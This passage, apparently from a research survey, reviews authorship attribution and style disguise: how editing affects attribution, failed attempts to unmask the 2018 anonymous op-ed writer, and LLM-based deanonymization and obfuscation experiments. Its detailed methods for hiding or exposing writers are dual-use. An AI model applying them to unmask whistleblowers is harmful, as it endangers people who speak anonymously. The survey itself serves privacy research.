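| Original | However the loading door has been broken since March, its like working inside a fridge and nobody in the office answers messages. |
| Copy-edited | However, the loading door has been broken since March. It's like working inside a fridge, and nobody in the office answers messages. |
| Rewritten | Night staff have worked beside a broken loading door since March. They compare the cold to the inside of a fridge and say managers ignore their messages. |
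| Quoted | One worker said a shift was "like working inside a fridge". |

The copy editor has added punctuation and split the run-on sentence, which hides those habits of the writer, but has kept every word in the same order. This kind of editing should hurt methods that use character sequences, which include punctuation, more than methods that count common words. A light edit can still matter if it changes a word that helps identify the author, such as the "upon" missing from one edition of the Federalist Papers.

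The rewritten version no longer has "however", the first-hand point of view or most of the original function words. Software that compares style might now match the text more closely to the editor than to Dana. The text still has the facts and argument that the complaint needs, as well as the comparison with a fridge.

The quotation preserves only five of Dana's words, too few for methods that rely on counting. Berman and colleagues found that language models also struggle with isolated quotations. Someone who pastes the whole article into a chatbot is mostly asking it to identify the reporter. However, reporters like to quote the most vivid phrase, and that may be the one people remember. If Dana has been complaining about the fridge at every tea break, her colleagues can identify her without software.

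### Traces of the editor

Editors can leave traces of their own style in a text, and stylometrists have looked for such traces in Harper Lee's novels. According to the Computational Stylistics Group, Lee submitted a manuscript to the publisher J. B. Lippincott in 1957, and her editor, Tay Hohoff, thought it read more like a string of anecdotes than a novel. About two years of revision turned it into *To Kill a Mockingbird*. When the early version was published in 2015 as *Go Set a Watchman*, some people suspected that Hohoff or Lee's friend Truman Capote had written part of *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

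Stylometrists applied Burrows's Delta to Lee's two novels and to books by other writers from the American South, using between 100 and 2,000 of the most common words. The two novels were each other's closest match. Capote's style was far from Lee's, and the only available book by Hohoff, *Cats and Other People*, showed no similarity to Lee's work.

They then cut *Mockingbird* into slices and compared each slice with *Watchman*, Hohoff's book and Capote's *In Cold Blood*. Slightly more than half the slices matched *Watchman*, including a long stretch around the trial, which *Watchman* only mentions. Many others matched Hohoff, especially near the end, where a man attacks the children.

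The result for the whole novel is much stronger evidence than the result for the slices. Every slice had to match one of three books, so some may have matched Hohoff's only because they resembled the other two even less. The study also used only one book, about cats, to represent her style. It gives fairly good evidence that the novel remained recognizably Lee's after a long and intrusive edit.

Baumler and colleagues found something similar when they had 81 people edit drafts by a language model, according to a summary in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). Editing moved the text towards the person's own style by about half a standard deviation, but it stayed closer to the model's style than to the person's unassisted writing. Wang reports that the participants' sense of how personal the text had become correlated only weakly with its measured similarity to their own writing (r = 0.24).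 Professional editors may well be more thorough than these participants, and the original drafts came from a model rather than a person, so the result is only suggestive for newspapers.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2024 study in which attribution methods did worse on texts that people and models had written together than on purely human ones. For verification, methods that counted short sequences were more stable.

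### The anonymous op-ed of 2018

On 5 September 2018 the *New York Times* published an unsigned op-ed whose writer, described by the paper only as a senior official in the Trump administration, wrote of working with like-minded colleagues to restrain the president. James Dao, the op-ed editor, told CNN (2018) that the paper had edited for clarity and house style and had made no special effort to disguise the writing. Business Insider reported that he told a podcast he had made no changes to the language, and that it might "give everything away". The accounts differ slightly, but both suggest no more than a copy-edit.

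Readers focused on the word "lodestar" in the op-ed, which called the late senator John McCain "a lodestar for restoring honor to public life". A podcast producer noticed that Vice President Mike Pence had used the word in several speeches, and the Virginia Gazette (2018) reported that a search of news archives for the word and Pence's name gave more than 200 results.

That is only half of a likelihood ratio, because it ignores how often other people use "lodestar". Don Foster, a retired English professor, said in Salon's *Right to remain Anonymous* (2018) that he searched two collections of government documents for the word and got 445 and 690 results, nearly all from other people. The writer could also have planted the word. Language Log's *Lodestar* quoted a White House official who had admitted months earlier to borrowing colleagues' idioms when leaking to reporters. Rachel Greenstadt,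 who studies disguised writing, said in Global News' *What forensic linguists say about the mystery author of New York Times op-ed* (2018) that her first instinct was to treat "lodestar" as a red herring.

In 1996 Foster had correctly named the journalist Joe Klein as the author of the anonymous novel *Primary Colors*. He warned that copy editors remove the evidence in spelling and punctuation, and that a single word proves nothing. He relied instead on phrases, including "first principles", "shared values" and "malign behavior", which led him to Jim Mattis, the defence secretary. He conceded that these phrases weren't proof. Others had drawn different conclusions from "malign behavior". A writer at *Slate* cited it as evidence that the author was the ambassador to Russia, and a data scientist took it as a sign that the author was someone in the State Department.

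The data scientist had first used statistics. Variance Explained's *Who wrote the anti-Trump New York Times op-ed?* (2018) compared the op-ed's vocabulary with 136,501 tweets from 69 administration accounts, giving extra weight to words that few accounts used. The closest match was Donald Trump, who often tweeted about Russia, which the op-ed mentioned five times. Kearney's *We put data science to the test* measured 107 features of cabinet members' tweets, such as punctuation and sentence length. Pence and Trump were the closest matches, but Kearney told readers not to trust the result.

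The most careful attempt was probably Wolfram's *Authorship Forensics from Twitter Data* (2019). It trained neural networks on character sequences in the tweets of about 30 people. The method named the right account 98.9% of the time on tweets held back from training. It was much less reliable on signed op-eds. It got many right but attributed an article by Joe Biden to Alex Azar, the health secretary, even though the training set included Biden's tweets. It found no clear match for the anonymous op-ed.

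On 28 October 2020, Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, revealed that he had written the anonymous critique of Trump (Freking and Miller, 2020, *Former DHS official says he wrote 'Anonymous' Trump critique*). None of these analyses had named him.

The choice of suspects and writing samples explains the failure to identify Taylor better than the *Times*'s editing does. Taylor wasn't in the cabinet, so Kearney's method could not have identified him, and he was probably missing from the other two pools. One political scientist had estimated that about 50 people fitted the *Times*'s description of the author. The analysts were also comparing an essay with tweets. Shlomo Argamon, a computer scientist who studies authorship, did mention the newspaper's editing as an obstacle, but he was pessimistic mainly because a proper comparison needs similar writing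 from every suspect.

Editing and ghostwriting may have distorted the comparison samples more than the op-ed. Staff write much of what appears under politicians' names. Wolfram's method found no match for two op-eds by Mitt Romney. According to the post, other people may have edited them heavily, or he may tweet in a different style. Another official's article matched the account of the White House economic advisers, which several people used.

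Rumours in Washington named Victoria Coates, a deputy national security adviser, as the writer of the op-ed, which she denied. Axios' *First look* (2020) reported that the allegations had strained her relationship with her boss before she moved to the Energy Department in 2020. The White House denied that the rumours had caused the move. The Washington Examiner reported that she was cleared of suspicion once Taylor came forward.

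Testing a current model on the op-ed wouldn't show whether better methods could have identified Taylor, because the model's training data probably includes reports that he wrote it.

### A larger test on news articles

A fair test needs many articles by known writers, and similar articles for comparison. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used two collections of journalism. The larger has over 2.5 million articles and more than 13,000 named authors. Their program calculates features such as average word length, sentence length and the number of punctuation marks, then gives them to GPT-4.1, which judges whether two texts have the same author.

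In the first test, half of the articles were by writers the program was looking for and half by other people. With 500 known articles per writer, its F1 score was 0.83 when looking for one writer, 0.60 for three and 0.36 for ten. With one writer and only ten known articles, F1 fell to 0.67, no better than attributing every article to that writer. Accuracy stopped improving at about 300 articles, which is normal for a reporter but far more than most people have published.

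In the second test, GPT-4.1 was given no named suspect and had to find 20 candidates through web search and its own knowledge. Its list included the true author for only 1.2% of 1,000 articles, and the full procedure never identified the right author. Zhang and Zhang then gave it a prepared database of writers, from which they had deliberately left some authors out. With the database, the shortlist of 20 included the true author 78% of the time, but the model's first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles. When the true author was on the shortlist, the model chose correctly 12.5% of the time.

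So the program struggled to tell journalists apart even after it had found the right group. House style may be part of the reason, since it makes colleagues write more alike, but news reporting also leaves little room for personal style. Editors had presumably worked on both the test articles and the known ones, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. GPT-4.1 is also much weaker than the models that did well in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

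Zhang and Zhang also tried to conceal who wrote the articles. In a method they call guided recomposition, the program lists the features that identified the writer and turns them into instructions for a rewrite, such as varying sentence length or replacing a favourite term. They compared this with simply asking a model to paraphrase the article.

| Test | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided rewrite |
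|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looking for one writer (F1) | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Database of writers (author in top three) | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing did little to hide the author from someone who had one suspect and 500 of the suspect's articles, but the guided rewrite brought the score close to chance. Wang describes the same pattern in a test with ten bloggers, where a classifier's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.37 after a plain paraphrase and to 0.26 after a guided one.

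Some of the instructions can change an article's structure or emphasis, and Zhang and Zhang checked the meaning only with a program that scores overall similarity. Two versions can score as very similar even if one contains a wrong date or name, so a newspaper editor would still have to check every fact.

### Edited fiction by writers the model knows

The results for fiction were very different. Most of the 206 stories and novel excerpts that Desai and colleagues tested came from literary magazines, whose editors had presumably worked on them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the pieces by writers it rated as very familiar, 20% of those by moderately familiar writers, and none of the 91 by unfamiliar writers. Any editing therefore didn't prevent the model from identifying the author of most pieces by very familiar writers.

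We can probably learn little about newsroom editing from this indirect evidence. Fiction editors usually try to preserve a writer's voice. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized a *New Yorker* story by Joyce Carol Oates partly from its fragmentary sentences, its habit of opening sentences with "For", and its menacing speech without quotation marks. A news editor would correct all of these, but a fiction editor would keep them because Oates intended them. The models also learned about Oates mainly from published books and stories, which were also edited, so if editing changes her prose in consistent ways, they will have learned the edited version.

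Most of these writers also remained identifiable after much heavier changes than a typical magazine edit makes. Desai and colleagues instructed another model to rewrite 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5 and make the style harder to identify. Opus 5.5 named 32 of the authors from the originals and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites.

### The missing before-and-after test

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries to identify the author of the same text before and after a journalist edits it. The closest substitute is *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), which tested how well language models could identify writers' first languages from English essays as software edited them more heavily. Accuracy stayed high after grammar correction, because word choice and ways of framing ideas survived. By the paraphrasing stage,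 it had fallen from 88.9% to 28.7%.

Identifying one person is harder than identifying a first language, and the two tasks use partly different clues, so these numbers don't carry over. But the design does, as Wang points out. A version for journalism could work like this:

1. Collect a few hundred unpublished drafts from consenting writers, ranging from well-known columnists to people who have published nothing.
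2. Have professional editors produce a copy-edited version and a rewritten version of each draft, and have a reporter write a short article that quotes it. At least two editors should work on each draft separately, to show how much depends on the editor.
3. Ask a current model to name the author of every version, first from memory and then from a list of ten people with samples of their writing. Some lists should leave out the true author, to measure false accusations.
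4. Compare each edited version with its own original, counting the authors who become unidentifiable and those who become identifiable.

The model would have to answer several times for each version of a text. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same Reddit comments five times, it was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. For the other 12%, its answers switched between right and wrong although the text had not changed. A researcher who ran each version only once could mistake that variation for an effect of editing.

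The researchers should also control for length. If a rewrite cuts a draft from 800 words to 400, they should test a 400-word extract of the original as well. They should also compare the reporter's chosen quotations with randomly chosen fragments of the same length, to see whether reporters tend to pick the phrases that identify people.

The samples of known writing should come in two kinds, published articles and unedited emails. An investigator outside the newspaper will usually have only the articles, whereas an employer like Dana's has the emails. Newspapers could already run part of this experiment, since many must have both the drafts contributors sent in and the versions they printed.

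## Disguising style by hand and with purpose-built software

Since about 2006, researchers have studied how well writers can stay anonymous by disguising their style. The results from before general-purpose chatbots are dated, because researchers tested the disguises against older attribution systems. Most of these systems were classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts by author, typically using a few hundred features such as word lengths and function words. Unlike Claude Fable 5.2, none could name a writer from memory. But an employer with a folder of staff emails could still run the same classifiers.

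### Hiding by hand

In an early study, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) changed a standard method's attribution of the Federalist Papers. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), altering 14 words per thousand was enough. However, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, point out that this study altered only the numbers given to the program, so nobody had to produce a readable essay.

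Brennan and colleagues instead tested real writing by 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without advice on how to do so. In the other, they described their day while imitating Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, after reading a 2,500-word extract. The whole task took about an hour.

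The researchers trained three classifiers on the existing writing. With 40 candidates, the best one identified the author of undisguised samples about 82% of the time. When people hid their style, only that classifier did better than guessing. Imitation also reduced accuracy to about chance or below. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and the passages did have shorter sentences and simpler words.

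Machine translation worked less well. The researchers translated texts from a separate group of 12 writers into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. The accuracy of two classifiers fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% after Google translated the texts through one language. The third classifier, which uses a writer's choice of synonyms and ignores the 319 most common words, scored 84.5% before translation and 84.8% after translation through Japanese and back. Translation probably left much of the vocabulary this classifier relied on unchanged.

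Translating text into another language and back also damaged its meaning. A line from *The Road* about how the things you put into your head stay there forever became "Remember that the things that you are dead set on always there" after translation into German and back.

### A repeat with a control group

The original experiment probably overstated how much disguise helps. It compared disguised passages about a neighbourhood or a day with undisguised essays on subjects people had chosen. A person's old essays often share a subject, which makes them easier to match to each other. Accuracy would therefore have been lower on the new passages even without disguise.

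In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) repeated the study with a control group. In 2019, they asked participants to describe their neighbourhood and randomly assigned each person to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally as part of the control group. They also ran the control group's essays through Google Translate.

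| Disguise | Writers | Right author, 10 candidates | Right author, 20 candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21 | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Hiding one's style | 27 | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 17 | 21.5% | not tested |
| Translation through Japanese | 21 | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Translation through German | 21 | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Translation through German and Japanese | 21 | 28.9% | 23.6% |
| Random guessing | | 10.0% | 5.0% |

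The classifier was right only 37% of the time when choosing among ten candidate authors of undisguised text. Disguise lowered accuracy further, and hiding one's style brought it close to chance.

The translation evidence is better controlled in one way, because it compares two versions of the same essays. The results for hiding one's style and imitating another writer's compare different people, so a few unusually skilled or careless writers could have affected them. The published p-values are tiny, but they make the results look more certain than they are, because they come from 1,000 random line-ups drawn from the same few writers.

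Translation had also improved since the original study. It usually kept the meaning, though one sentence about getting close to a neighbour became "I approached me from another man who lived on my street". It copied the misspelling "optomistic", which could identify someone who often makes that mistake.

If Dana disguised her complaint as well as the average participant, a similar classifier would name her about 14% of the time instead of 37%. But a program that had to choose one of the ten night-shift workers would name an innocent colleague the other 86% of the time. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often attributed disguised passages to the same few people. If Marcus writes like those people, he could be blamed for Dana's complaint.

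### Three tests of a good disguise

The PAN competitions included obfuscation tasks from 2016 to 2018. The organisers judged disguised texts on whether they were safe, sound and sensible. A safe text can no longer be traced to its author, a sound one keeps the original meaning, and a sensible one reads naturally enough not to attract attention.

A text can easily pass two of these tests and fail the third. Dana's original complaint keeps its meaning and reads naturally, but it doesn't hide who wrote it. "The loading door has been broken since May" also reads naturally, but it changes the date from March. "The freight portal has endured fracture since March" mostly keeps the facts, but the odd wording would make readers suspicious.

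Checking meaning by hand is slow, so researchers often use a program called METEOR. It scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, counting synonyms and different forms of a word as matches and lowering the score for changes in word order. The score is a poor substitute for a human reader. A wrong date would barely lower it, as with the similarity score that Zhang and Zhang used, and a faithful paraphrase in completely different words could score badly.

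### How automatic tools rewrite a text

Disguising a text by hand takes effort, and *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) mentions paying strangers to do it as one alternative. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which paid workers' rewrites hid authors better than round-trip translation and kept more of the meaning. But a whistleblower who hires strangers has to show the text to more people.

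A program called Anonymouth pointed out which writing habits to change and left the rewriting to the author. Eight of the ten people in a trial hid their style successfully. Nobody has maintained the software, and Wang and colleagues describe it as virtually unusable on current computers.

Mutant-X, which Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Girl Has No Name*, does the rewriting itself by searching over word substitutions. It makes many copies of a text, replaces some of the words in each with words of similar meaning, and sometimes joins parts of two copies. It keeps the highest-scoring versions and repeats the process until a chosen classifier no longer names the author or the program reaches its limit. The score is

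score = 1 / (0.75 × C + 0.25 × (1 − M))

where C is the classifier's confidence in the true author and M is the METEOR score. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident that Dana wrote the original. The original has an M of 1, because it matches itself perfectly, so its score is 1.7. A rewrite that lowers the confidence to 20% but has an M of only 0.5 scores 3.6. The program therefore strongly prefers the rewrite, even though it may have lost some of the meaning.

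Mutant-X cut a classifier's accuracy from 87% to 23% in its best result, which used five candidate authors and had an average METEOR score of 0.54. Across eight experiments, it lowered accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, with an average METEOR score of 0.51. Three leading tools from the PAN competitions lowered accuracy by only 14 points, with a METEOR score of 0.38.

Many of the substitutions were harmless, such as "infants" for "babies", but others were not. The program replaced "toolbox" with "wrench" in a sentence about managing one's online reputation, and "If this is a fact" with "If this is a hunch". Mahmood and colleagues call the second change fairly subtle, but it could ruin an accusation of misconduct.

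*JAMDEC* (2024) uses constrained generation, in which a small language model rewrites a text under rules about which words the new versions must contain. The system doesn't need to train on the author's earlier writing. A system like this also has to check what its sentences mean, because a rewrite can keep most of the important words and still reverse the meaning, as when "nobody in the office answers messages" becomes "the office answers messages".

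StyleRemix, which Fisher and colleagues presented in 2024, adjusts features of style such as formality and length separately, which makes it easier to see what the program has changed. However, a habit that none of these features covers may survive, and shortening a text can remove details the writer needs.

Wang, who led the replication, wrote in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (2025) that automatic tools had rarely disguised style as well as people did by hand, and that they took technical skill to use. General-purpose chatbots have since made automatic rewriting much easier.

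### Why fooling one classifier may not fool another

The 23% result for Mutant-X comes from a test in which the investigator used the very classifier that the program had been trying to fool. Mahmood and colleagues also tested the same rewritten texts on other classifiers:

| Investigator's classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|
| The one Mutant-X was trying to fool | 87% | 23% |
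| Same features, different algorithm | 90% | 90% |
| Different features, same algorithm | 77% | 63% |
| Different features and algorithm | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network based on word meanings | 73% | 77% |

The increases are probably due to chance. The percentages fit a test of about 30 texts, so each text would be worth about three percentage points. But the disguise clearly didn't carry over well.

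Part of the reason is that Mutant-X stops as soon as its chosen classifier attributes the text to someone else. By then it may have changed only a few of the features that matter to that classifier, and only enough to change the result. Its rewrites left punctuation and words such as "the" almost unchanged, so a classifier that gives those features more weight could still identify the author. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) therefore had Mutant-X continue after its first success. This should help against other classifiers, but the extra substitutions may also damage the meaning.

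Someone hiding their identity from an employer usually can't know which system the employer will use, so a test where the classifier is known in advance is closer to a best case for the writer than a realistic one.

### Attributors trained on disguised texts

An investigator who suspects a writer used a particular tool can run the candidates' known writing through the same tool and train a classifier on the results. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, using posts by 15 bloggers. Their classifier correctly identified the author of 76.7% of undisguised posts. The table shows its accuracy on posts disguised with Mutant-X or with DS-PAN, which simplifies sentences using fixed rules.

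| What the classifier trained on | DS-PAN posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undisguised posts | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Posts disguised with either tool | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Posts disguised with the same tool | 68.6% | 75.7% |

Training the classifier on posts disguised by Mutant-X almost completely cancelled the program's effect. The classifier probably learned to rely on writing habits that Mutant-X doesn't change. If the investigator guessed the wrong tool and trained on its output, accuracy fell by up to 20 points, but the classifier still did at least as well as one trained only on undisguised posts.

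A wrong attribution can still help identify the real author. In the 2019 tests, one of the five authors was wrongly named only for texts by one other author. An investigator who knew this could infer the real author from the wrong name, although Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that few investigators would have such information.

Disguise by hand is harder to undo this way because an employer has no program to run everyone's old emails through. The employer would need samples of how each person writes when trying to disguise their style.

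### Traces of a disguise

Software can also detect that a text has been disguised. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, used early language models to measure how predictable each word was in its context. Automatic substitutions tend to leave odd words in otherwise ordinary sentences, and a detector can learn this pattern. On scholarly texts and blog posts disguised with three tools, the best detectors had an average F1 score of 0.87.

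Mutant-X's substitutions were much harder to detect than the sentence simplifier's changes. On the scholarly texts, the average detection error rate was 72% for Mutant-X and 7% for the simplifier. Disguises that worked were also somewhat easier to detect, perhaps because hiding an author takes larger changes. When the researchers kept only the texts that had fooled a separate attribution system, the best F1 score for detection rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on the scholarly texts and from 0.77 to 0.83 on the blog posts.

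These scores are probably too optimistic, because the researchers tried 160 detector designs and reported the best for each set of texts. Disguised texts were also fairly common in the tests, making up about 13% of one set of blog posts. The best detector on that set wrongly flagged nearly 2% of ordinary posts. If only one post in a thousand were disguised, about 96% of the posts it flagged would be ordinary. The detector would be more useful to someone who already had a reason to suspect a particular text.

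Detecting a disguise doesn't reveal who wrote the text, but it could prompt an investigator to look more closely or to train a classifier on the output of likely tools. Earlier research also had some success in detecting text disguised by hand, apparently because people who try to hide their style tend to make similar changes. A detector trained on such texts may mistake someone who always writes in short, plain sentences for someone disguising their style.

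## Rewriting with a general-purpose language model, to hide or imitate a writer

Unlike the purpose-built tools, a chatbot can rewrite a whole text so that it reads naturally, which is one of the three tests of a good disguise. Whether the rewrite also hides the writer depends on which features of the original text identified them.

### One paragraph before and after

Suppose that Dana's complaint includes this paragraph, with two spaces after each full stop:

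> However the night rota got changed twice last week and nobody told us. The loading door's been broken since March. I did nine years on trawlers and was never this cold. However nobody in the office answers messages, its like posting letters down a well.

She asks a chatbot to disguise her style without changing the meaning, and gets this:

> Management changed the night schedule twice last week without telling staff. The loading door has been broken since March. I worked on trawlers for nine years and never felt cold like this. Messages to the office go unanswered, as if I were dropping letters into a well.

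| Cue | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Two spaces after each full stop | Gone |
| "However" at the start of sentences | Gone |
| "Its" for "it's", and a comma joining two sentences | Gone |
| The British word "rota" | Gone |
| The order of the points | Unchanged |
| The comparison with a well | Survives in slightly different words |
| The rota, the door and the unanswered messages | Survive, but the whole night shift knows about them |
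| Nine years on trawlers | Survives, and may fit only one person |

The chatbot's rewrite removes most of the evidence used by a program that compares punctuation and function words. But the text still mentions trawlers, so a manager who knows that Dana used to work at sea could identify her, as could a language model that learned about her from posts about fishing. To hide from them, Dana would have to remove the mention of trawlers or tell the chatbot to do it.

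### How often models still name the writer

Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite real texts from their attribution experiments, making the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, and then Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon each tried to name the original author. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person, averaged over the two rewrites.

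| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidential reviews by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting reduced the models' correct answers by more than 60% on the confidential reviews, by about a third on Reddit comments and published reviews, and by less than a quarter on stories and papers.

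Some of the smaller drops could be chance. Opus 5.5 named an author of 41 of the 118 original papers and 37 of the rewritten ones, a drop of about 3 percentage points. Its accuracy varied by about as much, from 21.6% to 25.6%, across three runs on an unchanged sample of 176 texts. But both models did worse on both rewrites of every kind of text, so rewriting probably provides a little protection even for stories and papers.

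The differences between kinds of text make sense if models identify people from the content that survives rewriting. A paper describes its authors' own research and often cites their earlier work, and a faithful rewrite keeps both. A peer review is about someone else's research, so more of the evidence of who wrote it is probably in the wording. Accuracy may have fallen less for published reviews than for confidential ones partly because some reviewers cited their own work. Across the full set of published reviews, about a third of Opus 5.5's correct answers were for reviews that did this. The confidential reviews also came from only six people, so one or two reviewers with an unusual style could account for much of the drop.

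Even after the rewrites, Opus 5.5 could still name most of the story writers it knew best.

These results may understate how well an investigator could identify a writer, because they don't include Claude Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors. They may also understate how well a writer could hide. The researchers used a single prompt that told Argon to keep the content, whereas Dana could ask a chatbot to remove personal details, reorder her points and cut the comparison with a well. The published results also don't show how well Argon's rewrites preserved the meaning, so some authors may have gone unidentified because their rewrites left out a revealing fact.

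### Why rewriting hides some people and not others

In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) reported separate results for 25 people (ten Yelp reviewers, ten film reviewers and five bloggers), because an average can hide large differences between them. For each person, they trained verifiers on hundreds of known examples. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, to paraphrase other texts by the same people and hide who wrote them.

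The strongest verifiers, built on BERT, had an average F1 score of 0.94 on the original texts. The average fell to 0.63 when GPT-4 paraphrased the texts and to 0.50 when Llama did. GPT-4's paraphrasing lowered the score by less than 0.2 for 14 of the 25 people and by at least 0.7 for six others. One film reviewer's score fell from 0.99 to 0.01, while another's fell from 1.00 to 0.98.

How well paraphrasing hid the same person could depend on both the language model and the verifier. One Yelp reviewer's text scored 0.91 originally, 0.84 after GPT-4 paraphrased it and 0.04 after Llama did. A simpler verifier, which measures features such as punctuation and word length, gave the GPT-4 version 0.28. Dana therefore can't conclude much from a colleague's success with the same chatbot, or from a test against one verifier.

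Shokri and colleagues suggest that people fall into two groups, those whom paraphrasing hides well and those whom it hardly hides. A statistical test supported this for Llama's paraphrases but not for GPT-4's. The test included only 25 people, so it could easily have missed a real pattern in GPT-4's paraphrases.

The differences may arise because each person's writing is recognizable by different habits, and a general request to paraphrase changes only some of them. To test this, the researchers found the feature that contributed most to recognizing each person and told the model to change it. In one prompt, for example, they requested more double quotation marks. GPT-4 made the requested change for 22 of the 25 people and Llama for 21, but the benefit was modest. Against the simpler verifier, the personalized prompts lowered the average score of GPT-4's rewrites from 0.68 to 0.55 on blog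 posts, from 0.58 to 0.51 on film reviews and from 0.42 to 0.40 on Yelp reviews. With Llama, they made the film reviewers slightly easier to recognize.

Another possible reason is that the verifier used content. A verifier trained on hundreds of reviews by someone who watches mostly horror films could learn to recognize reviews of horror films, and a paraphrase would still be about a horror film. The experiment didn't separate style from content. It also didn't measure whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so Llama may have hidden people better partly by changing what they had said.

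### A style profile or a neutral style

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, also tried to tailor the disguise to the writer. They had a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, describe a person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five writing samples, then rewrite other texts to suppress those habits. They tested the method on ten bloggers, in the experiment Wang's survey describes, and on nine prolific writers of Google reviews.

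The researchers compared this with two simpler instructions, one to paraphrase and one to use a neutral style. The table shows the F1 score of a classifier they trained to tell the writers apart.

| Version | Ten bloggers | Nine reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Neutral style, with no profile | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Style profile of the writer | 0.26 | 0.21 |

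Most of the improvement over plain paraphrasing came from asking for a neutral style, and the profile made hardly any further difference to how well people were hidden. Someone in Dana's position could therefore hide almost as well without giving the chatbot samples of her writing. The researchers argue that the profile helped to preserve information, but the evidence is mixed. In automated scores for similarity of meaning, the profile did slightly better on the blog posts and the neutral style did slightly better on the reviews.

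Rewrites that hid the writer better tended to change the text more. The classifier scored 0.26 on blog posts rewritten by Llama and 0.49 on those rewritten by MiniCPM3, another small model. MiniCPM3 therefore hid the writers less well, but its rewrites stayed closer to the original meaning, with a similarity of 0.82 compared with Llama's 0.70. In one of Llama's rewrites, a blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became an intriguing piece about "human behavior patterns". A similar rewrite of Dana's complaint might describe a broken door as a maintenance concern.

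The most impressive success rates for hiding have the same problem. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) attacked a verifier called BigBird. They started with pairs of texts, each text about 250 tokens long, that BigBird had correctly attributed to the same author, and counted a success whenever rewriting one text made BigBird give the opposite answer. Their best method succeeded for 83% of pairs of fan fiction and 92% of pairs of celebrity tweets. It used Mistral 7B, another small open model, with a prompt to think strategically and paraphrase at most 30% of the text.

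In the original text of one published example, a burst of light engulfs Voldemort and his followers and makes them vanish. In the rewrite from the most successful prompt, the light is gone and Harry Potter's fight is "causing the enemy's demise". Part of that prompt's success rate may therefore come from lost detail.

A plain request to paraphrase succeeded for 90% of the tweets but only 23% of the fan fiction. When the researchers paraphrased only part of each story, BigBird still verified authorship well until they had changed about half of it. This suggests that paraphrasing a few sentences gives little protection against this verifier.

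### When the investigator expects a rewrite

An employer who thinks that Dana used a chatbot can train a classifier on rewritten text. This approach almost completely cancelled the effect of Mutant-X, but it worked less well against rewriting with a language model. When Khan and colleagues trained a classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.35, still less than half of its original 0.77. A likely explanation is that a chatbot replaces the punctuation and common words that Mutant-X left almost untouched, leaving fewer of the writer's habits for the classifier to learn.

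The employer would also have to guess which chatbot Dana used, and a language model might help with that. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models and asked other models to identify the source of each one. Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but they rarely named the exact version. The texts were also written from a brief, which may make them easier to recognize than rewrites of a person's complaint.

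Another approach is to try to restore the original style. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) had some models disguise texts and others imitate the original authors. They report that imitation partly reversed the disguise over repeated rounds, although disguising was generally more effective. This is weak evidence that an investigator could recover Dana's style, because scores for the two tasks barely differed. On their measure of similarity to an author's genuine writing, the four models tested scored 0.10 to 0.12 when hiding the author and 0.11 to 0.13 when imitating them.

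### Who is the author of a rewritten text?

In all these tests, the correct answer was the person who wrote the original text. That is reasonable if the chatbot changed only the wording, but less clearly so if it wrote every sentence from a short description or suggested some of the complaints.

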